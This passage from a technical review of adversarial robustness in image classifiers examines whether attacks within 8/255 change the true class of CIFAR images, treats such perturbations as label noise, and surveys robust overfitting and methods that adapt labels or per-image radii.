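*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect with a different kind of classifier, which combines predictions from many layers of a network and several resolutions of the image. Fort attacked it within 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and showed a lecture audience two of the successful results with a short list of classes. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. This is an anecdote based on two hand-picked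 images and a short list of answers, and Fort co-invented the defence, but it suggests that the effect is not limited to one network. The note also reports that a programming error in an earlier attack on this defence let perturbations meant to stay within 8/255 build up to as much as 160/255, so the radius is worth checking before trusting such images.

### How much of the loss the attack caused

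Bartoldson and colleagues say that people fail on around 10% of the attacked test set and attribute this to invalid images, but the 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. The 10% comes from the average accuracy of the three human judges, which the researchers put at 90.46% for the whole attacked set, assuming that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right.

That average implies that a typical judge labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, or 64%. Accuracy on the clean versions was 25 points higher, at about 89%, so people misread roughly one in nine of the unaltered photographs. The images are only 32 pixels wide and the set is a selection of difficult ones, which makes this error rate less surprising. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it got 632 of the 2,629 wrong without any attack.

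| | Images | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network's errors under attack | 2,629 | 26.3% |
| Judged invalid | 727 | 7.3% |
| Average judge's errors, attacked versions | about 954 | 9.5% |
| Average judge's errors, clean versions | about 297 | 3.0% |
| Errors added by the attack | about 657 | 6.6% |

The attack thus accounts for about 6.6 of the 9.5 points that people lost, and the photographs for the other 3. (The study gives the drop as "25%". If that is a relative fall rather than a difference in points, the attack's share is about 5.6.) The researchers applied their rule only to the attacked versions, so some of the 727 invalid images may also have been unreadable from the start. The standard AutoAttack program does not alter an image that the network already misclassifies. If the researchers used it this way, the 632 images were never altered, and any invalid ones among them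 provide no evidence about the ball.

The judges are the study's weakest point. All three were from the team that trained the network and knew what the images were for. They also saw each clean image after its attacked version, so they had two looks at the same object, whereas Sharif and colleagues used separate groups to avoid this. GPT-4 labelled only 44% of the attacked images correctly, and a better model might recognise more of them. Under the researchers' rule, one confident human was enough to make an image valid, even if the other two saw something else. An extra judge could therefore make an image valid but never invalid, so a larger panel using the same rule would find fewer invalid images. Requiring a majority would probably find more.

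Even so, the effect is real. Every judge's accuracy dropped by at least 21% between the clean and the attacked versions, which is far too much to be explained by carelessness. The size of the effect is less certain. For attacks on this network, a fair estimate seems to be between 3% of the test set, counting only deceptive images, and 7%, counting all the invalid ones. An attack designed to change what people see might do so on more images, and an attack on an ordinary network would do so on far fewer.

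### The predicted ceiling on robust accuracy

The human study was meant to explain another result in the same work. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data, and fitted formulas (scaling laws) that predict the loss under attack. With generated images as good as real ones, their main formula is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

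where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. A straight line fitted to their results converts the loss to accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

At the largest fitted size, 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the three terms are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48, which gives an accuracy of about 74.5%. As the numbers of parameters and images grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but the third stays at 0.48, so accuracy levels off at 89.8%. This is close to the 90.46% from the human study. The researchers take the agreement as support for both figures and conclude that perfect robustness is impossible.

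The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also fitted an alternative formula with a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to 86.8%. The main formula gives about 84% with images from one of their best generators instead of perfect images. These accuracies are for a PGD attack, and AutoAttack usually lowers them by another percentage point. The ceiling is also extrapolated far beyond the data. They estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to reach human performance, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used.

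The two figures also measure different things. About 3 points of the human loss come from mistakes on clean photographs, and the rest come from errors on images made to fool one particular network. A network near the ceiling would face attacks computed on itself, and these might change what people see in more of the images or in fewer. The constant in the formula could come partly from invalid images, but also from the network design or the training method, which the researchers kept largely the same throughout.

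Perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 is still possible in the strict sense, because the test compares each prediction with the label kept from the original image, and the classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would match all of these labels. It would predict "horse" wherever the kept label is "horse", including at points where people see a dog.

The human study therefore limits only the score of a classifier whose labels match people's. If an attack could make the same 727 images invalid for such a classifier, the classifier's robust accuracy would be at most about 92.7%. A network that scored much higher would probably be insensitive to changes that people can see, as the MNIST networks trained at large radii were. Current CIFAR-10 networks score about 74%, so most of their errors are still real, and a higher score at 8/255 still mostly means a better classifier.

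### Noticing a change and seeing another class

Noticing a change in an image is different from seeing a different class, but researchers often justify a radius by saying that people cannot see the perturbation. Experiments on whether people notice the change have also produced conflicting results, even at the same radius.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 330 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten bird photographs in five versions (unaltered, and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255) and said whether each image had been altered. They seldom detected the changes at 1/255, but detected most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The task made detection fairly easy, because participants saw examples beforehand and saw the clean version of every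 photograph during the test.

Two other studies found lower rates at 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested perturbations meant to stop image generators from imitating a person's photographs. Volunteers tried to pick the altered version of a face from a pair. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested an attack on models that take images and text, and had people sort 50 images into altered and clean.

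| Share of altered images that people identified | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, each image judged alone | most | over 80% | not tested |
| Faces, altered and clean version side by side | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| Attack on image-and-text models, each image judged alone | not tested | 27% | 42% |

For the faces, guessing would give 50%, so 61% is only a little better than chance. The 35% at 4/255 is worse than chance, probably because there were few pictures. How visible a perturbation is at a given radius also depends greatly on the attack method. In a further test at 16/255, ten people had to pick the 20 most altered images out of 40, each of which had been attacked by one of four methods. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% of those from each of two others.

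None of these participants had to say what the picture showed, so the 80% figure for birds doesn't show that any label changed. Redgrave and Czajka use the figure to argue that attacks at 8/255 are too conspicuous to count as successful when a person is checking the images, and that robustness at 1/255 or 2/255 matters more.

People can also fail to notice a change that does alter the class. Someone who sees a deceptive image without its original may see a dog and have no reason to suspect that the photograph was of a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues did not ask their judges whether the images looked altered, so how often this happens is unknown. Asking the same people what class they see and whether the image looks altered would be useful, at smaller radii as well. No panel in these ℓ∞ experiments named the classes of images attacked at less than 8/255.

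## Random and worst-case directions: when kept labels become wrong

In the studies above, people misread images that an attack had altered. Gaussian augmentation also keeps the original label for each noisy copy, and at σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 these copies lie about three times as far from the original image as the farthest corner of the 8/255 box. At that noise level, the kept labels are probably still more accurate than those in adversarial training, because the direction of a change matters as well as its size, and random noise seldom moves an image towards another class.

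### Why random noise seldom reaches another class

Like a network, the labelling oracle has boundaries between classes, such as the one where a picture stops looking like a horse and starts looking like a dog. Suppose that this boundary is 1.5 from some CIFAR-10 image in ℓ2. A perturbation of that length fits inside the 8/255 box if it spreads over most of the pixel values, so an attacker could reach the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the share of noisy copies that cross it is Φ(−1.5/σ), the same formula as for a network's boundary. This share is about 4 in 10⁵¹ at σ = 0.1 and 3 in 10 million at σ = 0.3. Even at σ = 0.5, where the copies lie 27.7 from the image, it is 1 in 740.

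The √n rule of Fawzi and colleagues implies that a perturbation in a random direction would need a length of about 83 to cross this boundary. The distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is only 55.4, so a straight line in a typical random direction leaves the range of valid images before it reaches the dog images.

Both calculations hold only if the boundary is nearly flat, which Fawzi and colleagues tested only for networks. The boundary between the labels people give could be more curved. The best evidence that it behaves similarly comes from a study by Gaziv and colleagues, in which chosen perturbations changed most of people's answers and random ones of the same length changed very few.

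Noise loses some of this protection if it favours certain directions. An attacker who is limited to a random 1% of the dimensions, but can choose any direction within them, needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest possible one. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with a perturbation built entirely from faint copies of three words, which changed a network's prediction even though the picture looked the same.

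### When strong noise hides the class

Strong noise can make a label unreliable without moving the image to another class. Let f(x) be the probability that a careful judge gives x its original label. An attack of small ℓ2 length ε can lower f by about ε‖∇f‖. The first-order effect of random noise of the same length is about 1/√n as large, and it raises f as often as it lowers it. On average, this effect cancels and leaves the curvature term (σ²/2)Tr(H), as in the earlier expansion of the loss, where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of f. A clear picture is near the maximum of f, so the trace is negative and f falls as σ² grows. Many directions each contribute a little to this fall, and none has to point to another class.

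Suppose that a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ only in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, by 0.2 in each of the patch's 27 colour values. The two pictures are then 0.2 × √27 = 1.04 apart. Given a copy of one of them with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, an ideal judge who knows both originals chooses the one nearer to the noisy copy and is wrong with probability Φ(−1.04/(2σ)).

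| σ | Ideal judge's error rate | Odds for the right picture, typical copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | over 10²³ to 1 |
| 0.3 | 4% | 400 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 9 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 1.7 to 1 |

Real judges would do worse, because they don't know the two candidates in advance. Larger features are much easier to distinguish under noise. If the same contrast extended over 400 pixels, the ideal judge would be wrong only 0.03% of the time at σ = 1. The largest safe σ depends on how small the deciding detail is, so no single σ is safe for a whole dataset.

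In this example, the label stays correct throughout the usual ball. To reach the halfway point between the cat and the dog, an attacker must change each of the 27 values by 0.1, and the 8/255 limit allows only 0.031. Noise at σ = 0.5 still often hides the detail. The label-consistency assumption can therefore hold at every point in the ball but fail for many noisy copies.

These failures damage training in a different way. Noise is independent of the label, so if equal numbers of cats and dogs turn into similar unreadable pictures, half of those pictures keep the label "cat". The output with the lowest cross-entropy is then 50% for each class, which is correct. With enough noisy copies, training on kept labels teaches the network to output probabilities that match the evidence left in the picture.

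Unlike Gaussian noise, an attack depends on the label. It makes pictures of cats look more like dogs and vice versa, so a picture that looks somewhat like a dog is labelled "cat" more often than its appearance justifies.

### Adversarial perturbations as label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this mismatch amounts to label noise, meaning wrong labels in a training set. They treat an image's true label as a probability distribution over classes, because people can disagree about an unclear picture, and assume that the labels of clean images follow this distribution. A worst-case perturbation then shifts the distribution, but the perturbed image keeps the clean image's label.

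They measure the shift by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. The expected share of wrong labels is at least the average of this distance between the true labels and the kept ones. To bound the distance, they consider a single gradient step of size ε that lowers the true probability of the original label. Their result is

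share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(c/S) − (ε²/4)C − √(ln(2/β)/(2N)).

- ε is the radius of the ball.
- q is the data quality, the average true probability of the label that each clean image carries. The quantity 1 − q therefore measures ambiguity.
- c and C are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability anywhere in the ball, over all directions.
- S is a limit on its slope.
- N is the number of training images, and β is the probability that the bound fails.

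The first term comes from the slope of the true probability. An ambiguous image has a true probability below 1, so it must lie some distance from the nearest point where the probability reaches 1. The slope is zero at that peak, but with enough curvature it must be appreciable at the image. A step of size ε then lowers the probability by roughly ε times the slope. The second term allows for the change in slope over the step, and the third for sampling error. With 50,000 images and β = 0.05, the third term is about 0.006.

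For small radii, the bound grows in proportion to both the radius and the ambiguity. Beyond ε = (1 − q)c/(SC), the squared term makes it fall again, which reflects a loose bound rather than better labels. If every clean image is unambiguous, q is 1 and the bound gives no information. It therefore does not cover the most striking failures, the MNIST digits that people all agreed on before the alteration but read as a different digit afterwards.

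Dong and colleagues also give an example in which a small shift affects many labels. Everyone labels 1,000 identical pictures "horse", then an attack lowers the true probability of "horse" to 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the nine remaining classes. The total variation distance between the original and altered label distributions is ½(0.1 + 9 × 0.011), or about 0.1. If judges labelled each altered picture afresh, about 100 would get another label. Adversarial training keeps the label "horse" for all 1,000, so by this count 10% of its labels are wrong, even though "horse" is still by far the most probable label for every picture.

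The count is correct, but these errors may not affect training the way ordinary wrong labels do. In a dataset where 100 horses carry the label "dog", a network has to memorise individual pictures to fit them. Here all the labels agree, so the network can fit them by always predicting "horse", and its only mistake is to be 100% confident instead of 90%. The labels conflict when the altered horses resemble other training images labelled "dog". Dong and colleagues suggest applying the example to images with similar features, but the bound does not measure how often such conflicts occur.

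### The curvature conditions

The bound has a more basic problem. It requires c to be positive, meaning the true probability of the original label must curve upwards in every direction throughout the ball. But the proof starts from a point where this probability reaches its maximum of 1, and a function cannot curve upwards in any direction at a smooth maximum. The assumptions therefore contradict each other if that point lies in the ball, and if it lies outside, the proof uses curvature in a region the assumption does not cover.

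One could try to repair the proof by requiring the probability to curve downwards from its peak by at least c in every direction. That condition is consistent but implausible for images, because many changes, such as a slightly different shade in one corner of the background, hardly affect what a picture shows. The smallest curvature over all 3,072 directions is therefore close to zero, which makes the bound close to zero too.

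A second theorem replaces the ideal classifier with a trained network, on the grounds that adversarial training makes the network's probabilities approach the true ones. That guarantee requires many training images in each small ball. At radii near 8/255, almost every CIFAR-10 image probably needs a ball of its own. If so, the upper bound on the approximation error is above 4, which is uninformative because the error is a total variation distance and can never exceed 1.

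The basic argument doesn't depend on either theorem. If the true probability has any slope at an image, a small step against the slope lowers it, and the kept label does not reflect the change. But neither theorem shows how large the effect is on real images, so the case has to depend on experiments.

### Training on fixed adversarial or noisy images

Dong and colleagues took 5,000 random images from the CIFAR-10 training set and altered each one once, using ten-step PGD against an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They then trained a second network, with about nine million parameters, on these fixed images for 1,000 epochs using standard training. With perturbations of 16/255, its test error fell, rose, then fell again. There was no such rise with unaltered images or with Gaussian noise at "80/255". Dong and colleagues conclude that a perturbation leads to overfitting if it distorts the true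 labels, and that Gaussian noise does not distort them.

Dong and colleagues chose a value as large as 80/255 to make the test error comparable with that of the adversarial run. They call this value a radius but do not state whether it is σ or a limit on the change in each pixel value. If it is σ, the noisy copies lie about 17.4 from the originals. If it is a limit, they lie at most that far away, and perhaps much closer. The adversarial images lie at most 3.5 from the originals.

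They added the noise once and did not redraw it. This makes the comparison fairer, since fresh noise each epoch would have made the noisy images harder to memorise than the adversarial ones. It also makes the experiment less like Gaussian augmentation in practice, which often uses new noise each time.

If 80/255 is σ, the noise must have hidden some details. At that level, the ideal judge in the patch example would be wrong about 5% of the time, and even at the lower σ of 0.25, Ford and colleagues' network got only 62.2% of noisy test images right. So the noise probably changed the true label distributions. It is safer to say that it made some labels uncertain without biasing them towards wrong answers.

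The two training sets also differ in that only the adversarial perturbations contain information about the label, because the attack uses the label to compute them. A network could learn that an image pushed away from "horse" is a horse, a rule that works on the training set but fails on ordinary test images. Test error could then rise even if people still saw the original class in every picture. Attacking towards a class picked at random from all ten would distinguish this explanation from wrong labels, because the attack would still change the true class but its pattern would not reveal the kept label.

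### Robust overfitting and the second descent

Ordinary adversarial training recomputes the perturbations in every epoch. After a certain point, further training continues to reduce the robust error on the training images but increases it on test images. This rise in test error is well established, and Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named it robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

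| Dataset and radius | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

One simple explanation for robust overfitting is label noise. The network first learns the patterns that most labels support. Later it starts to fit the examples whose kept labels no longer match the perturbed images, which distorts its predictions on new images. *Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also links robust overfitting to memorising such labels.

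The explanation predicts more overfitting with larger balls and more ambiguous images, and experiments agree. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild at a radius of 2/255 and becomes more severe at larger radii up to 8/255. Dong and colleagues found that overfitting weakened when they trained only on high-quality images, measuring quality by the average probability that ten adversarially trained networks gave to the image's label. Neither result shows that wrong or ambiguous labels are the cause, because a larger ball makes the task harder even if all its labels are right, and the quality score would be high for any image that is easy to learn.

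Labels that people would see as wrong can't easily explain the ImageNet results in ℓ2. Rice and colleagues give the radius as 76/255 in one place and 128/255 in another. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, either would change each value by less than half a grey level. Even a radius of 3 would change each value by only two levels. Hardly any photograph would show another class after such a change, yet the robust error rose by almost 32 points. Many ImageNet labels are ambiguous because many of the classes are similar, but under the bound, ambiguity matters only in proportion to the radius.

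Dong and colleagues found further support in very long training runs. With a fixed learning rate, the robust test error of a fairly large network fell, rose, and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error fell and then rose, while a small network's fell throughout. Researchers had already seen the larger network's pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, in ordinary training, where it often requires many wrong labels. The usual interpretation is that a network's predictions become distorted when it first fits the wrong labels, and that a large enough network eventually fits them more smoothly.

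Rice and colleagues had considered double descent and robust overfitting separate phenomena. In their experiments, widening the networks produced double descent, but networks of every width still got worse with longer training. The longer runs show that robust overfitting can be the early part of a double descent. They don't show that wrong labels are the cause, since other difficulties in fitting the training set might produce the same curve. When the learning rate dropped in steps, as is common in practice, the second descent did not appear within 1,000 epochs. Dong and colleagues suggest that the very small final learning rate delayed it.

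### Overfitting when every label is right

Robust overfitting would be good evidence of wrong labels only if it did not occur without them. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, prove that it can occur in linear regression with perfectly correct outputs. The true output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the attacker may move an input only in directions that leave this output unchanged. Let a be the model's error along the true weight vector, which has length 1, and let b be the length of its weights in all other directions. The robust error for an attack of length ε is

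a² + (1 + ε²)b² + ε√(8/π) · b√(a² + b²).

Without an attack, a and b count equally, but an attack makes b count more because the attacker can use only the wrong directions. Suppose a model that fits the training data exactly has a = b = 0.5, and a small penalty on the weights changes these to a = 0.55 and b = 0.45. The ordinary error rises from 0.500 to 0.505, while the robust error at ε = 0.4 falls from 0.77 to 0.74. Fitting the training data exactly is therefore best for ordinary error but not for robust error, even though every output is correct.

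The regression models train on clean data, so perturbations cannot have corrupted their labels. Donhauser and colleagues also found the effect in adversarially trained linear classifiers, but the training perturbations there could cross the true boundary, so this result is weaker evidence against the label-noise account. They also trained small networks to tell 1s from 3s on MNIST after removing doubtful images, and stopping early again gave better robust accuracy than training to the end.

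Wrong labels don't always cause overfitting either. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced a random selection of CIFAR-10 labels with wrong ones during adversarial training, making a new selection every epoch. They started with 5% of the labels and raised the share whenever robust accuracy on held-out images declined. The final network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.93%, slightly below its earlier best of 48.74%. Without the wrong labels, accuracy fell from a best of 48.09% to 43.30%. A network can't memorise a label that changes every epoch, whereas an adversarial image keeps the same label throughout training. The result is therefore compatible with Dong and colleagues' argument, but wrong labels seem to do harm mainly when they are consistent enough to learn.

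A rival explanation is that some images are too hard for the network even though their labels are right. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 robust networks of each of several designs and looked for training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust stage. They found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger network. Raising the share of these images in ResNet-18's training set, up to 20%, made overfitting worse. In their theoretical model, the network cannot represent the feature that determines these images' class, so it fits them by memorising irrelevant details.

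Lee and Chung argue that the images are not simply corrupted, because larger networks can learn them. But these are training images, and a larger network can also memorise more wrong labels, so the difference in numbers does not show which explanation is right. Both explanations predict that less confident labels on these images would help, and they do. When the training labels came from another network's probabilities, robust accuracy fell from its peak by 0.53 points if that network was uncertain and by 7.23 points if it was confident.

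*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes another explanation, based on features that several classes share. *PRBench* (2025) describes a theory in which taking the maximum over the ball makes the loss a less smooth function of the network's parameters, which widens the gap between training and test results. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further work on the stability of training and on the complexity of robust functions.

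With too little data, adversarial training can even give worse robust accuracy than ordinary training while all labels remain correct. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for a linear classifier. Each example has one feature equal to +r/2 or −r/2, which determines the class, and many random features that are unrelated to it. The attack can change only the first feature, by less than r/2, so it never changes the true class. When there are fewer examples than features, the robust error is

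Φ(−(r/2 − t)(r/2 − ε)/g),

where t is the radius used in training, ε the radius used in testing, and g a positive number that depends on how well the random features happen to separate the training examples. The error always increases with t. Training against the attack shrinks the useful feature, so the classifier relies more on the random ones. With r = 12, 1,000 features and 50 examples, g is roughly 4.5. At ε = 4.5, ordinary training then gives a robust error of about 2%, and adversarial training at the same radius gives about 31%.

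Clarysse and colleagues observed the same reversal on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attack blacked out a 2 by 2 block of pixels. With more images, adversarial training was better again. Their result concerns attacks aimed at the evidence for the class, and ordinary norm-ball attacks often have only a small component in that direction. Still, Dong and colleagues' fixed-image experiment used 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, so too little data may have contributed to its overfitting.

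None of these experiments had people label the adversarial images used in training, which would be the most direct way to count wrong labels. The nearest estimate comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. In the test images they examined, attacks at 8/255 on one strong network made about 3% to 7% of the labels doubtful or wrong. The share in training could be lower because the training attack is weaker than AutoAttack, or higher because it targets images that the network has learned to fit very closely. Label noise on that scale could contribute to robust overfitting at 8/255, but the regression proof and the ImageNet results make it unlikely to be the only cause.

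## Replacing the fixed ball and the fixed label

If attacks at 8/255 leave even a few percent of images with doubtful labels, one remedy is to train with less than full confidence in the original label. Researchers have also tried fitting the radius to each image, replacing the ball with a region of another shape, and correcting the test instead of the training. Most of these proposals replace one part of the label-consistency assumption with an estimate.

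### Labels that depend on the perturbed image

Dong and colleagues keep the ball but drop the kept label. They first train a network adversarially in the ordinary way. This network, the teacher, then supplies labels for training a second network of the same design. For an adversarial image x′, the second network trains on

label(x′) = λ · p(x′; T) + (1 − λ) · (original label).

p(x′; T) is the teacher's class probabilities for x′, computed after dividing its raw scores by a temperature T. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The mixing weight λ is the share of the label that comes from the teacher. The method relies on the assumption that an adversarially trained network's probabilities describe a perturbed image better than the original label does.

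For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues used a temperature of T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. Suppose the teacher gives a perturbed horse 90% for "horse" and 10% for "dog". The temperature changes these to 82% and 18%, and mixing in the original label gives 85% and 15%. If the teacher had given 90% for "dog" instead, the label would be 65% "dog" and 35% "horse", so an image that has come to look like a dog can be labelled mostly as a dog.

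They choose the values of T and λ that give the lowest average cross-entropy on attacked validation images, which the networks do not train on. On a large enough set, this average is lowest when the probabilities match the true ones. They prove that a suitable temperature can bring the teacher's probabilities closer to the true ones on images it classifies correctly. Mixing can do the same on images it gets wrong, if one class has a true probability of at least one half.

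The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Training labels | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | kept | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | teacher, T = 2 and λ = 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | teacher, T and λ set by the rule | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | kept | 24.79% | 19.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | teacher, T and λ set by the rule | 26.36% | 26.24% |
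| Tiny-ImageNet | kept | 17.20% | 15.40% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | teacher, T and λ set by the rule | 18.29% | 18.39% |

The new labels almost eliminated robust overfitting and raised the best accuracy by one or two points. This gain is useful, but it doesn't show that the new labels are closer to what people see, because less confident labels would also help with images that are merely hard to learn. Robust accuracy still compares each prediction with the kept label, so "dog" counts as an error on a horse that now looks like a dog. The rule for T and λ has a similar problem. It requires the true labels of attacked validation images, and if those are copied from the clean images, it selects the values that best predict the kept labels.

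Another method, self-adaptive training, changes the labels during training. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the method also gives hard images less weight, about 0.4 for the hardest tenth of the training set compared with almost 1 for the easiest tenth. Hard images are not necessarily mislabelled, so this may also reduce the influence of correct labels.

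### A radius for each image

Other researchers keep the original label but give each image its own radius. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a small perturbation can turn an image near a class boundary into another class, and that forcing a large margin around such images distorts the network's boundary. Their method adjusts each image's radius once per epoch. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) describes the rule: the radius grows by a constant factor if the attack fails and shrinks by a constant factor if it succeeds.

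Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, work with the margin directly. The margin d(x) of a correctly classified image is the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. Their training minimises

sum over correct images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · (sum over misclassified images of the ordinary loss).

The first sum pushes the boundary away from each correctly classified image until the margin reaches d_max. A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge, so the network trains on the clean version. The number β balances the two aims.

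"MMA Training" finds the margin by running PGD at an initial length, then searching along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. The paper proves that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point moves the boundary outwards. Adversarial training with a fixed radius raises a lower bound on the margin if the radius is smaller than the margin. If the radius is larger, it raises only an upper bound, which need not enlarge the margin.

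In *CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020), both the radius and the label vary. Each image starts with a radius of zero. The trainer attacks at a radius 0.005 larger and adopts that radius if the attack fails, up to a limit of 8/255. The label becomes less certain as the radius grows. At the limit, the original class gets about 72% of the probability on average, and the rest is split randomly among the other classes.

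Cheng and colleagues illustrate the case against a large fixed radius with two classes of points on a plane, each at least 1.75 from the line that separates them. Adversarial training with a radius of 1 recovers nearly the right line. With a radius of 4, no line can classify every point correctly under all the allowed perturbations, so training fits only some of the points and puts the line in the wrong place.

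They also collected published results for Wide ResNets, a family of large image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attacks differ somewhat between studies.

| Training | Clean images | PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| Radius adjusted after each attack (Balaji and colleagues) | 91.34% | 48.53% | 56.80% |
| Margin maximisation (Ding and colleagues) | 84.36% | 47.18% | not given |
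| Radius and label adjusted (Cheng and colleagues) | 93.48% | 73.38% | 61.88% |
| The same, with an extra loss term | 89.61% | 73.16% | 71.67% |

Balaji and colleagues' method improves clean accuracy but modestly reduces accuracy under PGD. Margin maximisation does worse here on both measures, though Ding and colleagues report that it achieves higher average accuracy over a range of attack sizes, without having to tune the training radius.

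The figures above 70% are probably much too high. One of the networks lost 11.5 points when the attack changed from PGD to Carlini–Wagner, which suggests that PGD was missing errors. The extra term that recovered most of those points resembles the Carlini–Wagner attack's objective. Cheng and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached only 73.71% under that attack, after training on hundreds of millions of generated images. In a separate test on a smaller network, adjusting only the radius or only the label did not significantly improve robust accuracy.

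These methods also measure distance to the network's decision boundary, but keeping labels correct depends on the distance to the true boundary between classes. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes Balaji and colleagues' aim as choosing the largest radius within which all images belong to the same class. But their rule enlarges the radius when an attack fails, and an attack fails whenever the network keeps its prediction, even if the true class has changed. In the earlier frost example, a classifier with its boundary at 9 degrees predicts frost throughout a ball of radius 5 around −1, so the rule enlarges the ball even though it already extends 4 degrees above freezing. Cheng and colleagues' method limits the radius to the usual 8/255. Within that limit, it shrinks the radius for images that are hard for the network to classify, whether or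 not their labels are in doubt.

### A radius taken from neighbouring examples

In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) define the right radius without reference to the network being trained. To show how a fixed radius r can go wrong, they begin with two points that have different labels and lie less than r apart. An accurate classifier fails the robustness test at both points, because each lies in the other's ball. A classifier that gives every input the same label fails at only one, so it has better robust accuracy despite being wrong on half the data.

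The alternative to a fixed ball and a fixed label starts from the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error. It extends this classifier to regions without data by assigning each point there to the nearer class. A network should keep its prediction constant within the largest ball around an input where the Bayes classifier's prediction is constant. An input counts as an error if the network misclassifies it or changes its prediction inside that ball.

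Chowdhury and Urner concede that their measure is not technically a valid loss function, because nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real images. As a substitute, they set the radius around each training example to c times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most ½, balls with different labels cannot overlap.

They give an example with four points on a plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have label 0, while (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have label 1. The left-hand pair is only 0.2 apart, so a fixed radius can be at most 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 satisfies this radius but passes needlessly close to the lower right-hand point. With c = ½, the right-hand points, which are 1.1 apart, each get a radius of 0.55, and the boundary has to pass between them at height 1.45.

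The training method draws random points from each ball and gives them the example's label, which is similar to Gaussian augmentation with a different noise level for each example. Small networks trained this way had the lowest error, or tied for it, on four of five two-dimensional test shapes. On "Sines", the error was 3.8%, against 7.1% with the best fixed radius and 10.4% without augmentation. The method also had the lowest error, or tied for it, on six small tables of real data. Some of those differences amount to very few cases, however. The immunotherapy errors of 7.4% and 18.5% appear to be two and five patients out of 27. The experiments also used c = ⅔, at which balls with different labels can overlap.

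The theory supports the method only weakly for images. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the nearest-neighbour rule still reaches any desired accuracy after this augmentation, if labels are deterministic and there are enough examples. But the number of examples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) independently proposes regions that vary from point to point, and proves that an ideal classifier can be robust on them and as accurate as the Bayes classifier.

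Adapting the radius to the data also doesn't fix the problem with distances between examples. For the frost reading of −1, the nearest reading without frost is 19, so c = ½ gives a radius of 10 and extends the label "frost" up to 9 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ distance from a training image to the nearest one of another class is 0.479, so the average radius would be about 0.24, nearly eight times the usual one. People often failed to recognise attacked images even within 0.1. Random points from such a ball might mostly keep their labels, but requiring every point in it to keep its label would be much less safe than the requirement it replaces.

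### Directions towards other classes

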